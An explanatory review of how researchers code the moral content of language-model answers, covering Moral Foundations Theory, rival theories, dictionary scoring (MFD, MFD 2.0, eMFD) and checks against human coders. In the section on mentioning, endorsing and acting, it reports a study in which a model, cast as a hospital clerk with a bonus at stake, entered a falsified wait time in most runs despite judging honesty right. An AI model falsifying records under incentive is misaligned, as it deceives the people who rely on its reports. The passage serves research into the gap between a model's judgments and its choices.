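# Coding the Moral Content of Language Model Outputs: Moral Foundations Theory and Its Rivals

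## What coding a model's moral language involves, and the theory behind the usual categories

In the social sciences, coding a text means sorting its content into categories by fixed rules. Researchers code the moral content of language models' answers to find out what values those answers express. Most take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), which holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct intuitions, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists developed the theory to explain why people disagree about right and wrong. Other psychologists have developed rival theories, under which the same sentence can fall into a different category.

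An exchange in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) illustrates the work. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether it is right for someone to report a burglar they see clearing a house of its valuables when the burglar is their best friend. The model answered yes, because burglary is a serious crime, others could come to harm, and personal relationships "shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act". The researchers then asked whether people actually report the friend. The model answered no, because loyalty and the distress of betraying a friend may prevail.

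The researchers searched both answers for words from a list of moral words and calculated the share of matches under each foundation. The first answer scored 0.6 for fairness, 0.2 each for care and authority, and zero for loyalty. The second scored 0.67 for loyalty and 0.33 for authority.

The second answer uses the vocabulary of loyalty, but only to predict what other people do, without expressing approval of them. The first answer scored zero for loyalty, yet it directly addresses the claim of friendship and rejects it. The first answer is therefore better evidence of how much weight the model gives to loyalty.

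### From an answer to a conclusion

Researchers take six steps to get from answers like these to a statement about a model. They elicit text, choose categories, use a tool to assign the text to those categories, aggregate the results, compare the totals with a baseline, and infer something about the model. The whistleblowing experiment included all six steps, and each involved a choice that could have been made differently.

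The burglary prompt was one of 1,296. The researchers crossed three questions (is it right to report, do people report, do you report) with four levels of severity and four degrees of closeness, from stranger to family, and wrote 27 variants of each combination. Six models answered every prompt three times, giving a yes or no and a reason each time.

A coding scheme is a set of categories and the rules for assigning text to them. The researchers used four of MFT's five foundations, dropping sanctity because its words hardly ever appeared. The choice of scheme limits which moral content the coding can record. For instance, o3-mini's first answer appealed to property rights, but MFT has no category for property.

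The instrument, which applies a scheme, may be a word list, a trained classifier, a prompted model or a human coder. The whistleblowing team used a version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list in which "companion" counts towards loyalty. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead prompted a language model to assign each value term to one of six foundations, or to answer "None" if the term named no value.

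Aggregation affects the numbers considerably. The models' rationales contained about five listed words on average, so adding or removing one word can change a share by about twenty percentage points. Because the shares add up to one, a few extra loyalty words also lower the fairness share, even when the model wrote just as much about fairness.

A loyalty share of 0.67 means little without a comparison to another question, another model, or people. The whistleblowing study mainly compared the three questions with one another. For 80 scenarios, four people also chose the foundations at stake. The models' loyalty shares correlated positively with the human choices (about 0.7), but their care shares correlated negatively (about −0.54). The negative correlation could be due to the models' forecasts or the word list, and this comparison cannot show which.

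The researchers inferred that models account for loyalty's influence on people but give it little weight in their own decisions. Their evidence includes the models' choices as well as the word counts. The models chose to report in over 90 per cent of cases when asked what is right or what they would do, but in about half when asked what people do.

Later steps can go wrong even when the instrument works as intended, and researchers assess agreement with human labels separately from construct validity. Many instruments give each text a score. To test one, researchers take texts labelled by human readers and compute the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the instrument ranks a random text with the label above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With an AUC of 0.8 for loyalty, a text that readers marked as loyalty outranks an unmarked one in eight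 pairs out of ten. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. An instrument can have a high AUC and low construct validity if the readers were marking something else, such as any talk of groups.

### Mentioning, endorsing and acting

A text mentions a value when it refers to it, and endorses the value when it treats that value as a good reason. A model acts on a value when the value affects what the model does. Word counts measure mentions, but published conclusions are often about endorsement or action.

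Even human coders sometimes confuse the values a text mentions with the values its writer endorses. Reinig, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis*, discuss a Reddit comment whose writer thought the Dutch politician Geert Wilders worryingly close to fascism. One trained coder labelled it authority, presumably thinking of Wilders's outlook. Two others chose equality, which fits the commenter's outlook. Reinig and colleagues think this mixing of perspectives casts considerable doubt on the construct validity of such labels. They also point out that a correct label can miss the main difference between two positions, as in American arguments about abortion, where both sides appeal to care, one for the unborn and the other for the woman.

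The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures more directly how far a person endorses each foundation, and researchers now give it to models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave it to 17 models and also asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance. Another model, GPT-4o, scored whether the advice affirmed the relevant foundation. Across the 16 models that could do both tasks, questionnaire scores correlated weakly or even negatively with the advice scores.

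People, like language models, show only a weak link between the values they state and the values they act on. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used ten general values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and benevolence. It compared what respondents said they valued with the options they picked in scenarios drawn from Reddit posts. The correlation was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 people, which is a reason not to infer stated values from choices, or choices from stated values.

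A model can judge an option wrong and still choose it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) posed each of 248 scenarios twice, once with the model as an observer who judges and once with the model as the person who must choose. In one scenario, a hospital clerk has to enter the average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a bonus that covers the clerk's job depends on the figure being under 30. As an observer, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently favoured the honest entry. As the clerk, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. It chose the option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. One other model showed such a gap between judgment and choice, and three showed none that the test could detect, so the gap is a property of particular models and their training.

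Asking models to reason more does not reliably bring their actions into line with their stated views. Reblitz-Richardson found that deliberating about the stakes moved both affected models back towards their own judgments. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested 4,941 scenarios and found that the dialogue models wrote still departed from their stated values after explicit reasoning. Rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. All this evidence about "action" comes from menu choices, advice and invented dialogue, which are closer to conduct than questionnaire answers are but are still text.

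### Moral Foundations Theory as its authors state it

Moral Foundations Theory began when Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, compared five works by other scholars: two on what human societies have in common, two on how they differ, and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the social situations that, according to each work, people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, and counted how many works included each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity as a fourth, based on research into rules about food, sex and the body. They mentioned an "ingroup" module only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth.

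In 2004, Haidt and Joseph held that loyalty to friends comes from reciprocity, and loyalty to chiefs and generals from hierarchy. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) lists loyalty as a separate foundation, concerned with forming cohesive coalitions. The example of the burglar's best friend fits the 2004 account rather better. A word list that puts "companion" under loyalty doesn't distinguish loyalty to a friend from loyalty to a group.

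Graham and colleagues summarize the theory in four claims and say that psychologists would have to abandon it if any one of those claims failed.

Nativism is the claim that the mind contains a first draft of morality, organized before experience. Moral foundations theorists draw a comparison with young rhesus monkeys, which learned to fear a toy snake from one video of a frightened adult but did not learn to fear flowers from a similar video. They suggest that children likewise learn revenge far more easily than love of their enemies.

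Cultural learning then modifies these innate predispositions. A girl who grows up bowing to elders in a traditional Hindu household develops, through practice, a sense of deference that a girl in a secular American home may never develop, although both were born with the same predispositions.

Intuitionism is the claim that moral judgments mostly arrive quickly, as feelings, and that reasoning follows in order to justify them.

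Pluralism is the claim that morality has several sources because our ancestors faced several recurrent social problems. Pluralists disagree with monists such as Lawrence Kohlberg, who derived all of morality from justice.

Each foundation has a virtue side and a vice side. Graham and colleagues pair each with an ancestral problem and with things that set it off now:

| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Present-day triggers | Virtues |
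|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Kindness |
| Fairness/cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
| Authority/subversion | Forging useful relationships within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Obedience, deference |
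| Sanctity/degradation | Avoiding communicable disease | Immigration, sexual behaviour that people consider deviant | Chastity, piety, cleanliness |

The theory's developers did not regard the list of foundations as final. Graham and colleagues allow that there may be 74 foundations, or 27, or only five. Haidt proposed liberty/oppression as a sixth in 2012, and newer versions of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality. The theory is descriptive, so a high score on a foundation does not indicate moral merit.

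Intuitionism raises a problem for coding written reasons. Haidt and Joseph warned that anyone who studies the reasons people give is studying "the rational tail that got wagged by the emotional dog". A model's rationale consists entirely of stated reasons, and MFT does not explain how a language model arrives at them. Coders can apply MFT's list of topics to machine text without further argument, but they cannot assume that the evolutionary explanation behind the list also applies.

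MFT also divides the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are individualizing because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are binding because they hold groups together. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, predicted that American liberals build their morality on care and fairness, and conservatives on all five foundations. Fairness would then make up half of liberal morality and a fifth of conservative morality. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, found the predicted pattern in four studies, which used ratings of moral relevance, judgments of statements and scenarios, reactions to taboo trade-offs, and counts of foundation-related words in sermons.

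There is little evidence so far on whether anything like this grouping exists inside a language model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. The directions the probes found showed no sign of the individualizing/binding split. But there are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory would occur by chance one time in ten, and the test could not have reached the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

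### How the theory became the default for machine text

Reinig and colleagues reviewed 116 papers on morality in text and found that 84 used MFT. The next largest group, 25 papers, used no particular theory. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) defend the choice of MFT in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, arguing that it covers values from many cultures and breaks morality into parts that researchers can analyse one by one.

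Convenience probably contributed as much to MFT's wide use. The sermon study produced a word list that other researchers could use on any body of text, and the MFQ supplied ready-made questions. Other teams then published large collections of tweets and Reddit comments labeled by foundation, which anyone could use to train a classifier. A researcher who wants to score ten thousand model answers can therefore start the same day with MFT, but would have to build most of the tools first to use another theory. Most papers also keep to MFT's original five foundations, whole or split into virtue and vice, and Reinig and colleagues suspect this is because the existing resources do. The availability of these tools is not evidence that the five categories suit what models write.

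The rival theories start from different ideas of what morality is. Morality-as-Cooperation (MAC) treats morality as seven types of solution to recurrent problems of cooperation. One type is respect for property, which would have given o3-mini's remark about property rights its own category. The theory of dyadic morality holds that people judge every act against one template, an intentional agent harming a vulnerable patient. Schwartz's ten values cover human motives in general, including some, such as achievement and pleasure, that few people would call moral. Some researchers start without a list and derive their categories from the text itself.

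The coding scheme affects what a finding is about. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had models choose between actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas and analyzed the values behind the choices using five frameworks. The models preferred care to loyalty in the categories of MFT, and self-expression to survival in those of the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion study.

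## Scoring a text with a moral foundations dictionary

A moral foundations dictionary is a list of words, each linked to one or more foundations. A program looks up every word of a text in the list and turns the matches into a score for each foundation. Researchers mostly use three English lists: the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), the enlarged MFD 2.0, and the extended MFD (eMFD). The same sentence can get quite different scores from the three lists, because their makers chose the words differently and because the eMFD needs its own formula.

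### Lists chosen by experts

*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* introduced the MFD, which was compiled by hand with the help of thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, to compare Unitarian and Baptist sermons. Zangari and colleagues count 324 entries, about 32 in each of ten categories (a virtue list and a vice list for each foundation). An eleventh category holds general moral words such as "good".

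Many entries are stems, such as "venerat*", which assigns every word beginning with those letters to the virtue side of authority. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that writes out the stems as 591 whole words. Stems save work but sometimes match unrelated uses. For example, "fellow*" covers both a fellow soldier and a research fellowship. An entry can also belong to two foundations. "Treasonous" counts towards both loyalty and authority (*Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations*, 2016), so a single use raises two scores.

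MFD 2.0 has 2,104 words. Its authors, who include two of the MFD's creators, started with words they considered typical of each category. They then searched for similar words in a word embedding, which represents words as points in space and places those from similar contexts close together. The authors chose by hand which candidates to keep. Opposites such as "obey" and "disobey" also occur in similar contexts, so an automatic search would probably have mixed virtues with vices. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) gives examples from the dictionary: "respect" is a virtue word for authority, while "chaos" and "enemy" are vice words for authority and loyalty, respectively.

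The categories in MFD 2.0 differ greatly in size. *The Moral Agenda and the Glass Ceiling*, a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, counts 660 words for sanctity, 470 for care, 431 for authority, 351 for fairness and 192 for loyalty. A longer list has more chances to match, although many of the sanctity words, such as "befoul" and "nunnery", are rare.

To test the new list, its authors had more than 1,000 people from 58 countries write essays of about 100 words, each on one of the ten categories. They then compared how densely each category's words occurred in essays on that category and in essays on the others. *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*, a guide to the list by the software company Provalis Research, describes this comparison and reports that the new lists had higher average validity than the old ones. The list's authors now recommend MFD 2.0 over the first version, according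 to *data_dictionary_MFD* (2023), the documentation of a software package that includes it. The test was fairly easy, though, because people who have to write an essay about betrayal will probably use the word. A model that advises someone about a friend can give loyalty a lot of weight without naming it.

Other teams have extended the MFD to new categories and languages. LibertyMFD covers the proposed sixth foundation, liberty, and builds on MoralStrength, a list of about 1,000 dictionary forms derived from the MFD. Husson (2024), in *Broadening the study of morality in multiparty settings through a novel dictionary*, presents validated French, German, Italian and Spanish translations. Translation can change a word's category. For example, in *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* (2018), *yujo* (friendship) translates "amity", "fellow*" and "comrad*",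 and counts towards both care and loyalty.

### The crowd-sourced eMFD

The eMFD's developers objected to the older lists on theoretical grounds. MFT describes moral judgments as quick intuitions, but a few experts had chosen the words by careful deliberation. The developers wanted to derive the words from many ordinary readers' reactions to moral content in context.

The developers collected online news articles of at least 500 words, published between November 2016 and January 2017 by ten American and international outlets ranging from Breitbart to The Huffington Post. To increase the sample's moral content, they dropped every article that contained no word from the original MFD. After quality checks and random sampling, they had 2,995 articles. Readers annotated 1,010 of these, and the developers kept the other 1,985 for validation.

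The developers recruited 854 annotators, matched to the US population on gender and political affiliation. Each received 15 randomly chosen articles, plus five that everyone read. For each article, the annotator was randomly assigned one foundation and highlighted the passages that seemed to reflect it. One annotator might look only for loyalty in an article while another looked only for care. This keeps the task simple and means that two annotators can highlight the same sentence for different foundations without disagreeing.

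The developers then kept only annotators who had spent at least 45 minutes on the task, articles that at least two people had read for different foundations, and highlights of three words or more. They left out the five shared articles to keep them from dominating the results. They also removed numbers, punctuation, names of people and places, and stop words (words such as "the" that carry little meaning). This left 36,011 highlights by 510 annotators, containing 15,953 different words.

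Each word then received five weights, one per foundation:

weight of a word for a foundation = times highlighted for that foundation ÷ times seen by annotators looking for that foundation

In a made-up example from the developers, annotators looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, giving it a care weight of 400/500 = 0.8. Actual weights can be much lower, even for plainly moral words such as "suffer", which has a care weight of 0.32.

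The developers kept a word only if it appeared in at least five highlights for some foundation and annotators had seen it at least ten times under each foundation. This left 3,270 words. The thresholds make the weights more reliable, but they can exclude a clearly moral word that news reports seldom use.

To distinguish virtue from vice, the developers rated the sentiment of each highlight from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) using VADER, a rule-based program. For each foundation, a word's sentiment score in the eMFD is the average rating of the highlights that contained it. For laboratory experiments, the developers also made a smaller version of 689 words that assigns each word to its strongest foundation and to either virtue or vice.

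A high weight means that annotators often highlighted passages containing the word, whether or not the word itself expresses the foundation. Nguyen and colleagues print a sample of heavily weighted words in which "pocket", "income" and "drivers" appear under care, and "swamp" and "rigged" under sanctity. The care words probably gained weight because they appeared near care-related words in longer highlights. "Drain the swamp" was a slogan of the 2016 presidential campaign, so the weight of "swamp" may reflect that winter's news more than any connection to purity.

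Almost 90 per cent of the eMFD's words appear in neither of the older lists, but the eMFD is not fully independent of the MFD, because annotators saw only articles that contained at least one MFD word. The practical effect may be small, since a 500-word article will usually contain one. But the rule excluded any article that discussed morality entirely in other words, and such articles would have been the best test of what the experts had missed. The same rule applied to the validation articles.

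### The scoring formulas

For the MFD and MFD 2.0, the usual score is a relative frequency:

score for a foundation = words matched to that foundation ÷ all words in the text

A loyalty score of 0.05 means that one word in twenty is on the loyalty list. A word listed under two foundations adds one to each count.

The eMFD score is an average over the matched words only:

score for a foundation = sum of the matched words' weights for that foundation ÷ number of matched words

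The eMFD calculation excludes words outside its list. A loyalty score of 0.15 means that the matched words have an average loyalty weight of 0.15. An MFD loyalty score of 0.15 means that 15 per cent of all the words in the text are loyalty words, so the two scores cannot be compared.

Researchers who want the balance between foundations convert the scores to shares:

share of a foundation = score for that foundation ÷ sum of the scores for all five

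The whistleblowing study's loyalty share of 0.67 was a figure of this kind. *The Moral Agenda and the Glass Ceiling* used MFD 2.0 to compare the moral language of women and men in Congress. In one analysis, which controlled for party, race, age and other factors, care's share of moral language was 3.1 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the shares for the other four foundations were all lower. We can't tell from the shares alone whether the women wrote more about care or less about the other foundations.

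### One sentence, three lists

Suppose a model gives this answer to someone whose brother has been stealing at work:

"It would be wrong to betray your brother, but the theft hurts his coworkers, and the law asks you to report it."

The sentence has 22 words. The matches below are illustrations chosen to resemble real entries. The MFD does list "deceive" under loyalty, "cruel" under care and "lawful" under authority, and MFD 2.0 lists "swindle" and "defraud" under fairness.

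If the MFD matches "betray" to loyalty, "hurts" to care and "law" to authority, but has no entry for "theft", then each of those three foundations scores 1/22, or 0.045, and fairness and sanctity score zero. If MFD 2.0 has the same three words and adds "theft" under fairness, then fairness scores 0.045 too.

For the eMFD, assume that five words match, with these invented weights:

| Word | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
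|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| betray | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| theft | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| hurts | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| law | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| report | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Converted to shares, the three sets of scores look like this:

| List | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
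|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFD | 33% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| MFD 2.0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| eMFD | 20% | 25% | 20% | 23% | 12% |

Fairness is absent under the MFD but has the largest share under the eMFD. Sanctity gets 12 per cent under the eMFD, although nothing in the sentence concerns purity, because every matched word has some weight for every foundation. A low but positive eMFD score is therefore weak evidence that a text touches on a foundation.

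Small decisions about which words to list matter just as much. MFD 2.0 lists "wife" under loyalty. If it also listed "brother" there, loyalty's share of the passage's matches would rise from 25 per cent (one of four) to 40 per cent (two of five). If the MFD listed "betray" under both loyalty and authority, as it does "treasonous", authority would make up half of the MFD total.

"Wrong" is the most openly moral word in the sentence, but it doesn't add to any of these scores. It expresses disapproval without indicating a foundation, so it would fit best in the MFD's general morality category, which Nguyen and colleagues don't score.

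All of the lists also miss the structure of the advice. The advice includes a concession that loyalty to a brother matters, followed by two reasons that outweigh it. A reader would conclude that the answer favors reporting. With MFD 2.0, the concession and the reasons add to separate totals, and loyalty ties with care, fairness and authority.

### Choices that change the score

The same word list can produce different scores depending on how a program prepares and counts the words, but papers often report that they "used the MFD" without describing this processing in detail.

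Lemmatization reduces a word to its dictionary form, so that "hurts" becomes "hurt". A stem such as "venerat*" makes this step unnecessary, but lists of whole words often need it because they omit some inflections. Nguyen and colleagues found that MFD 2.0 contains "desecrated" and "desecrating" but has "deify" without "deified". If a list had "hurt" and not "hurts", the brother passage would lose its only care word unless the program lemmatized it first. With MFD 2.0, the shares would then be a third each for fairness, loyalty and authority. Lemmatization does not link related words that are different parts of speech, so the noun "betrayal" does not become "betray".

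Programs differ on this step. Nguyen and colleagues check both the word and its dictionary form against the MFD and MFD 2.0. The eMFD's developers released a program, eMFDscore, which can also extract who does what to whom. The documentation of a later copy, PyPI's *A forked emfd from emfdscore*, lists lower-casing and removing stop words and punctuation among the processing steps, but not lemmatization. This copy also lets the user choose whether a word counts towards all five foundations or a single one. If "single" means each word's strongest foundation, sanctity's score in the brother passage drops to zero.

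Length matters too, because longer texts contain more listed words. Nguyen and colleagues checked 6,800 posts about family from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The correlation between a post's length and its number of matches was 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. Dividing the number of matches by length removed these strong positive relationships. The 0.98 correlation also means that eMFD words make up a fairly constant share of almost any post, so the raw number of matches is a poor measure of how moral a text is.

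Dividing by length creates its own problem when researchers compare models, because a wordy model will score lower than a terse one that makes the same moral points. For example, adding 22 words of neutral advice to the brother passage lowers its MFD scores from 0.045 to 0.023. The shares stay the same as long as none of the added words is on the list.

Extra words are more likely to match with the eMFD because it contains many everyday words. If three more words matched, each with a weight of 0.10 for every foundation, fairness would fall from 0.19 to about 0.16, while sanctity would hardly change. Padding a text therefore flattens its profile. Researchers may simplify the matching for a large corpus. The GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634-Million Article Historical Backfile* describes how this news-monitoring project scored its archive by lower-casing each article, stripping punctuation, splitting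 it into words and looking them up.

A text's length depends on how it is processed. The brother passage has 22 words, but some programs also count its three punctuation marks, which makes 25, and removing common stop words leaves only nine. One loyalty word then gives a score of 0.045, 0.04 or 0.11. These differences don't matter if every text goes through the same program, but they make it impossible to compare raw scores across papers with different processing methods.

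Many researchers merge virtue and vice words into a single score per foundation, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The merged score shows that a text concerns loyalty, but not whether anyone is being loyal. Separate scores give more detail but can also mislead. "Betray" is a vice word, but the speaker uses it to defend loyalty by saying it would be wrong to betray a brother. Someone who subtracted vice words from virtue words would conclude that the sentence opposes loyalty, when it treats loyalty as a good reason.

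None of the lists accounts for negation. If the opening is changed to "It would not be wrong to betray your brother", the meaning reverses but the matched words stay the same. Programs that remove stop words normally delete "not" before counting, so even the length is unchanged. The eMFD's sentiment values do not help, because the developers calculated them from news passages when they built the list. The program looks up the stored value for "betray" without assessing the sentiment of the new sentence.

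Some texts contain no listed word. "I would tell the manager what he did" is a clear decision to report, yet it might well match nothing in the MFD. The relative frequencies for such a text are all zero, but its shares are undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The eMFD average is also undefined when no word matches. Researchers must either drop these texts or count them as zeros. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six with no match and four with a loyalty share of 0.5. The average loyalty share is 0.5 if the six are dropped and 0.2 if they count as zero. A paper therefore needs to report which method it used and how many texts had no match.

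The opposite problem occurs when a researcher only checks whether a foundation is present. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a post of about 140 words by someone who has given up on a sister with a drug addiction. The post contains one authority word from MFD 2.0, "refuses", because the sister refuses help, so a yes-or-no measure counts it as a text about authority.

### How the eMFD's developers tested it

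The eMFD's developers ran four main tests on the 1,985 articles that no annotator had seen and compared the results with those of the older lists.

They started by correlating eMFD scores with MFD 2.0 scores for the same articles. The strongest correlations were between foundations of the same name, which is what one would hope for, but they varied widely:

| Foundation | Virtue | Vice |
|---|---|---|
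| Care | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Authority | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Sanctity | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The correlation of 0.62 for harm means that the two scores share about 38 per cent of their variation, so the lists measure something similar. For betrayal, the correlation of 0.16 means that they share less than 3 per cent, and a study could easily reach a different result by switching lists. The correlations don't show which list is better, since the eMFD was meant to pick up things that the experts had missed.

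The next test compared news outlets with different politics. Breitbart scored higher on loyalty and authority, The Huffington Post scored higher on care and fairness, and The New York Times was more balanced, though the developers describe the differences as slight. The older lists produced similar but less clear patterns. The developers took these results as a sign of the eMFD's validity because they match MFT's account of liberals and conservatives. That reasoning is fine for someone who already accepts the account, but it means eMFD scores from partisan news cannot also be used as independent evidence for it.

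The eMFD's developers also compared the scores with the articles' topics. Care scores correlated with articles about killing (0.36) and wounding (0.28), and fairness scores with articles about legislation (0.33). Articles about terrorism correlated slightly more with authority (0.31) than with care (0.26). The developers considered it a strength of the eMFD that care correlated more with killing than with wounding, since killing is the graver harm. The older lists did not show this pattern, as their correlations with care were 0.37 for killing and about 0.4 for wounding.

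This is not very strong evidence for the eMFD. A topic label records whether an article mentions wounding, and a good measure of care could reasonably correlate as strongly with that label as with the one for killing. The older lists detected the two topics at least as well as the eMFD did. The topic labels also come partly from keywords, so some of the agreement may reflect overlap between word lists.

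Finally, the developers used the dictionary scores to predict how often people shared 1,607 of the articles on Facebook, leaving out those with no shares and the most shared tenth. The eMFD scores explained only 2.9 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the share counts, but this was about four times as much as the MFD (0.8 per cent) or MFD 2.0 (0.7 per cent) explained. Sanctity was an especially strong predictor. The developers found that many of the words with high sanctity weights concerned sexual violence, racism and exploitation. Most readers would see these as serious harms or injustices, so the result may reflect outrage about harm more than concern for purity.

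Together, the tests show that eMFD scores vary with the content of news articles in mostly sensible ways. None of them checks whether human readers would assign the same foundation to the same passage, which later researchers have tested separately. The developers advise caution with texts that differ greatly from news and with very short ones, such as headlines and tweets, where a program may find few or no moral words. Both warnings apply to the answers that researchers elicit from language models, which are often only a few sentences long and seldom read like news reports.

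## Checking dictionary scores against human readers

To find out whether a loyalty score measures loyalty, researchers usually have people read and code a sample of the texts without seeing the scores. If the word list works, the texts that readers code as loyalty will tend to score higher than the others. It also helps to check which words produced the scores, since this is quicker and can expose obvious mistakes before anyone codes a text.

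### Which words produce the scores

Nguyen and colleagues audited the MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD by comparing their entries and running them on the 6,800 Reddit posts about family. The MFD and MFD 2.0 share only 281 words, less than half of the first list and about 14 per cent of the second, and 89.5 per cent of the eMFD's words are in neither. A small overlap does not prove any list wrong, because English has a large moral vocabulary and each list could contain a different sample of it. If so, the lists should still give high scores to the same texts, but the weak correlations between the eMFD and MFD 2.0 suggest that they often don't.

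The audit also found a bias in how posts mentioning parents were scored. MFD 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. With this dictionary, the 1,472 posts containing "father" scored higher for authority on average than the 2,180 containing "mother", and the "mother" posts scored higher for care. Mformer, a classifier that the same team trained on human labels, gave the two groups similar scores, so the gap probably comes from the word list rather than from what people write about their parents.

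An audit like this can find words that match when they shouldn't, but someone also has to read the texts to find moral content that matches no listed word.

### Party manifestos coded by hand

In *Moral reckoning*, Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) compared several word lists with trained coders. The 18 texts, about 18,000 words in total, covered migration, culture and the media and came from six German parties' manifestos for the 2021 federal election. They chose manifestos because parties use them to say what ought to happen, often in moral terms.

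Two linguistics students read each text in full and highlighted the values, acts and goals that it presented as right or wrong, along with concrete policy measures. They had to follow the party's view, regardless of their own. One student marked 1,084 passages and the other 1,144. Between 75 and 80 per cent of one student's passages overlapped with the other's, but only 45 to 48 per cent had exactly the same boundaries.

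Some of these disagreements were less serious than they looked. For example, the far-right AfD demanded strict punishment for false statements in asylum procedures. One student marked the whole demand as a moral goal, while the other marked only "false statements in the asylum procedure", as an immoral act. The labels were opposites, but both students understood the party the same way.

Four trained coders then labelled each passage with up to two foundations. They replaced fairness with equality and proportionality, and added liberty. All four agreed on a label for about half of the passages, and at least three agreed for 80 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Rehbein and colleagues kept the labels that at least three coders had chosen.

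They machine-translated the same texts into English and scored them with the MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD. They also used the German and English versions of the Multilingual Moral Political Dictionary (mMPD), a word list for political text based on the MFD. None of these lists separates equality from proportionality, so they recombined the two for the comparison.

For care, fairness, loyalty and authority, the scores from the two students' passages correlated at 0.79 to 0.98. These figures mostly show that the students agreed on which passages were moral, because the same four coders had assigned the foundations for both sets of passages. No word list correlated significantly with the human scores on all four foundations. The English mMPD came closest, with significant correlations on all but authority. The German mMPD, which needed no translation, had only weakly significant correlations on two.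 The MFD and MFD 2.0 did not even correlate significantly with each other for care or authority.

These results are for scores that divide the number of matches by the length of the text. When Rehbein and colleagues instead used each foundation's share of the matches, as the whistleblowing study did, hardly any correlations were significant. One likely reason is that a false match for one foundation also lowers the shares of the others.

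The lists did badly because only about a fifth of the coded passages named an abstract value such as freedom or justice, which a word list can find. Most described acts and goals in ordinary words. The coders marked "the right to family reunification" as care, "barrier-free accessibility" as equality and "preserving Germany's cultural identity" as loyalty, and the lists missed most passages of this kind. A model's advice probably also describes acts and goals more often than it names abstract values.

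The word lists also produced false matches. The MFD gave the Green party a high authority score because of words such as "legal", "authorities" and "position", including in a sentence saying that non-profit journalism needs legal certainty. The coders found no appeals to sanctity, but the MFD did, because it lists "sickness" and "exploited", and some parties had written about sick pay for artists. Even a correct total can include mistaken matches, as when the MFD counted "fighting the causes of flight" towards care only because "fighting" is on its list of harm words.

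Rehbein and colleagues conclude that dictionaries are not a valid way to study morality in text, which is a broad claim to base on 18 texts. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so some of the lists may match human judgment moderately well and still not reach that threshold. The dictionaries' mistakes are better evidence, because they follow from how word lists work and would occur in a larger sample too. Rehbein and colleagues also point out that the MFD's developers studied sermons instead of speeches at American party conventions because their list had not picked out distinctive moral content in the speeches.

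### Do people use the words for what they value?

Human coding can show whether a word list detects what a text contains. Researchers who study models often want to know what the writer values, which requires a different test. In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on people. They collected 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 English speakers who had also filled in the MFQ, and tried to predict each person's questionnaire scores from the posts, using a model fitted only to other people's data.

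The table gives the percentage of the variation in people's scores that each method explained. BERT is an early language model that represents words in context.

| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFD word counts | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| MFD 2.0 word counts | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| BERT | 8.8 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 20.9 |

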